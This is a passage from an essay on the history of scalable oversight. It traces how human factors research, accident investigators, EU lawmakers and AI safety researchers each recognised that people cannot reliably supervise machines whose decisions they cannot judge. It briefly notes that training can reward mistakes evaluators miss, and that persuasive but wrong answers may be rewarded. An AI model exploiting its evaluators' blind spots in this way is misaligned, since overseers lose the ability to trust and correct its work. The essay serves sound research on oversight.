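Wiener also missed much of what the two fields have in common. He thought people might always be able to understand a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", even if this took generations, so he worried mainly about how long it would take rather than whether they could do it. His best example of a learning machine was a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice and instruction. The programmer might not foresee its tactics, but anyone could see who had won. The program therefore had a reliable training signal, which an AI model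 lacks when its evaluators cannot recognise a wrong answer.

| Difficulty | Wiener, 1960 | Bainbridge, 1983 | AI safety researchers, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have too little time to check the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People cannot judge its decisions, however long they have | No | Yes | Yes, from 2018 |
| Supervisors lose skill and attention | No | Yes | Hardly discussed |
| A learning machine pursues a faulty goal | Yes | No | Yes |
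| Training rewards mistakes that evaluators miss | No | No | Yes |

A common source could thus explain why both fields worried about time, but it is a weak explanation for why both worried about ability.

Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, and urged them to imagine where new technology might lead, but he gave no method for either. Human factors researchers did much more, proposing simulator practice, better displays and planted faults. These remedies are for the operator, though, and Bainbridge's advice on the computer itself covered making its methods easy to follow, but not training it.

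None of the pre-2016 human factors work described in earlier sections proposes a way to train a system whose output people cannot judge. The closest example is the undersea robot arm Sheridan described, which learned to take a nut off a bolt by recording its operator's movements, but the operator could see whether the nut had come off. These works are a small part of a field that was about 70 years old by 2016, so an exception may well exist, perhaps in research on expert systems.

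The two fields therefore seem to have recognised independently that people cannot reliably supervise a machine that makes better decisions than they do. On this evidence, only AI safety researchers treated this as a problem of how to train the machine.

### Accident investigators would have noticed part of it

People were already encountering some of these difficulties in AI systems when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first described scalable oversight. About a month earlier, on 7 May 2016, a Tesla driving on Autopilot had a fatal crash with a lorry near Williston, Florida. The system had not distinguished the lorry's white side from the sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board named over-reliance on automation as one of the causes. It also found that Tesla's system for monitoring how drivers handled the steering wheel did not keep them engaged.

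Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, use this crash and the one in Tempe to argue that AI safety researchers concentrate on the wrong things. In both cases, people did not use a safety mechanism that worked. The Tesla driver could have overridden the system, and Uber's managers could have reviewed recordings of their operators. Raji and Dobbe think that a focus on a system's rewards and training misses failures like these, along with mistakes in ordinary engineering work such as specification, testing and maintenance. They cite Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on over-reliance, so they found human factors research by starting from accidents.

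Their example of scalable oversight is a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug proved dramatically effective against tumours with a particular mutation, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, although the trial included only four lung cancer patients. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

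The Watson case is a good example of the 2016 version of the problem, in which reliable judgement was scarce but available. It fits the later version poorly because the doctors could tell that Watson's advice was inadequate. Raji and Dobbe recommend using machine learning only where it suits the data, as IBM did more successfully with genetic information.

Raji and Dobbe also want researchers to test ideas about safety against real cases. That would correct the neglect of engineering and management, but it would direct attention to failures that someone has already noticed. Their sources date from 2020 or earlier, when few AI systems in use were better than their evaluators at open-ended work. Researchers who worked from accidents would probably have identified over-reliance quickly, but identified the problem of judging superior work only after it had caused recognisable harm.

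### Lawmakers found their own way to automation bias

European lawmakers were also concerned about automated decisions before AI safety researchers wrote about scalable oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation, which they adopted in April 2016, restricted decisions that a machine makes without human involvement.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, including the amendments in force on 27 July 2026. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

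For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border control may be exempt. Skitka and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to keep the two checks separate, since two people who watched the same automated aid together missed as many of its failures as one person did.

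None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting dates at 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

The AI Act's use of a psychological term does not mean that lawmakers adopted the science behind it. Providers build AI systems, but other organisations use them and decide how overseers work. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers deals poorly with design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may not achieve much anyway, because Skitka and colleagues found that training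 people about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

Another critic, the researcher Ben Green, reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight in 2022. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), Green argued that people may be unable to supervise AI effectively, and that institutions should require evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. One danger is that a nominal overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable.

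Sterz and colleagues also find a version of Bainbridge's impossible task in medical diagnosis, where experts may have to oversee AI built to outperform them. They propose four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to control their own actions and want to reduce the risk. Someone who cannot tell whether the AI is wrong fails the second condition, however much authority they have.

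This evidence makes it very likely that, even without AI safety researchers, people would have noticed the problem of overseeing AI in use. People in policy and law had separate reasons to study it, and psychologists had already supplied a vocabulary. The evidence is much weaker that they would have noticed the problem of overseeing training, because Article 14 and Green's criticism both concern systems in use and don't address the risk that a model learns its evaluators' mistakes.

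### Would anyone else have worked on training?

Merton complained that the idea of multiples had itself been rediscovered for centuries, as though "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". Similarly, from 1960 to 2016 people described parts of the oversight problem several times, but nobody in the works discussed here turned it into a problem for machine learning. Merton blamed the neglect of multiples on resistance among scientists. A simpler explanation for the delay over oversight is that developers did not yet train general-purpose systems on large numbers of human ratings. The delay is therefore weak evidence that only AI safety researchers could have made the connection.

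Once companies trained models this way, their engineers would probably have found the problem themselves. A developer who sees ratings rise while customers find more mistakes has a strong reason to ask what the ratings measure. If nobody had asked until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, work on the problem would have started about six years later than it did.

That estimate assumes the rest of history stays the same, which is doubtful. Christiano, Leike and Amodei, who helped write the founding papers on scalable oversight, had also helped develop training from human feedback in 2017. Without them, companies might have adopted this training later and met the problem of unreliable evaluators later. The researchers may have brought forward both the problem and the work on it, so it is hard to say how much time they saved.

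Oversight methods are the part of the field least likely to have developed without AI safety researchers, although some would have. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique in which a system offers a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds with it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. This improved accuracy on some tasks. But developers need examples with known answers to calibrate the probability, so the technique does not solve the problem of overseeing work that nobody can assess.

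Companies would probably also have built AI critics for code, because faulty programs fail and customers complain. They had less reason to invent debate or sandwiching experiments, which are meant for mistakes that neither the customer nor the evaluator can see. A persuasive answer containing such a mistake may earn as much money as a correct one, at least for a while. Academic researchers could have worked on these mistakes without a commercial reason, but they would first have had to take seriously a problem that few systems had yet caused.
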